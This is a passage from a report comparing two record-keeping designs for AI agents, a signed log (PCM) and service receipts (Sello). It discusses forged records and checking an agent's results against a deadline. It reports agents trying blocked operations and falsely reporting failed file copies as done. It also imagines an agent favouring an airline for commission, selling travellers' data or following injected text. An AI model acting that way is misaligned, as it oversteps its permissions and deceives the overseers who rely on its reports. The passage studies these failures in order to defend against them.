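| What it covers | Four types of claim | Any request to a service that issues receipts |
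| Typical size | 4.2–6.1 kilobytes for a message with one claim | 467 bytes per receipt |
| Typical computing time | About 1 millisecond to check | 0.45 milliseconds to create, 0.28 to check |

PCM and Sello both need little computation, though a PCM sender also has to wait about a second for a signed root that covers its latest records. The times reported for Sello exclude sending the receipt to a public log, which the service can do in the background. The organisational demands are greater, because PCM requires a company to run a signer and route important tool calls through an executor, while Sello requires outside services to issue receipts. Figuera acknowledges that current adoption is zero and that services have no reason to take part yet.

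PCM is therefore easier to start using, but its partners have to trust the signer. If the travel company runs the signer itself, PCM can expose a booking agent that made a mistake or followed injected text, but not a dishonest company. An independent signer or a receipt from the airline would help. The evidence for Sello is weaker, though, because Figuera measured its speed and argued informally for its security but did not test it against attacks.

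### Missing records, dishonest witnesses and hidden purposes

Both designs work only if the agent cannot act without being recorded, and agents do try operations outside the permitted set. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) gave agents a small set of permitted operations on a data storage service. Their software blocked 117 attempted calls to other operations, including 64 calls to an operation that offered another way to copy a file. A company that relies on a log has to block such calls as well as record the permitted ones.

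The party that keeps the record can also lie. Anyone with the PCM signer's key can forge messages, grants and log entries. Witnesses can expose a rewritten history, but they can't tell whether a record was true when the signer first added it. A service could also sign false Sello receipts for an agent's operator. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real ticket purchase should produce receipts from both the payment company and the airline. This works only if the two companies aren't colluding.

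Even complete and honest records don't show why an agent acted. If the booking agent favours one airline for its commission, the records will show a search, a connection to the airline and a purchase. If the agent also sells travellers' details, the buyer of those details has no reason to issue a receipt, and the agent won't choose to include that connection in a PCM message.

### Checking before or after the damage

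Evidence prevents harm only if somebody checks it in time to stop the action. With PCM, B can check Alice's approval before paying the refund. A Sello receipt appears after the airline has sold the ticket, so it can't prevent that sale, but the owner may see the receipt and withdraw the agent's access before the next one.

A client can also check the result directly. Orzechowski and colleagues asked agents running seven models to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds. In 56 trials without added faults, 23 copies did not arrive on time. Agents reported 21 of those 23 as done, in 20 cases after looking at the service's records. Some saw that the service had accepted the job and assumed the file had arrived. The researchers then worked out how other ways of deciding whether a copy was done would have performed on the same trials.

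| Basis for accepting the work | Missed copies accepted (of 23) | Timely copies not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 |
| No errors from the service | 14 | 1 |
| A language model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the file's size when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

The language model was too strict here, but Advani found that confident closing messages misled models into judging failed tasks as complete. Checking the result only once can also miss failures. In a similar test of deleting files, a single check accepted 9 of 16 failures, perhaps because the service takes time to update all its sites.

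The researchers had a separate program, rather than the agent, decide whether the task was done. The program checked the file's size at the destination every three seconds and released the agent's "done" report only if the file had arrived by the deadline. Otherwise, it waited longer or sent the agent back to try again. In 112 trials, half of them with an artificial delay, the program released 109 "done" reports, and later checks contradicted none of them. The other three trials ended as unverified. For the two models whose charges the researchers measured, using the program added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the model.

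These agents made mistakes but weren't trying to fool the program, and a file of the right size can still have the wrong contents. The method also needs access to the real result. For the flight, the planning agent's software would have to look up the ticket in the airline's records, and could wait to book the nonrefundable hotel until it found the ticket. If the booking agent has already bought the wrong ticket, the lookup can't prevent the charge, and the records can only help the user claim the money back.
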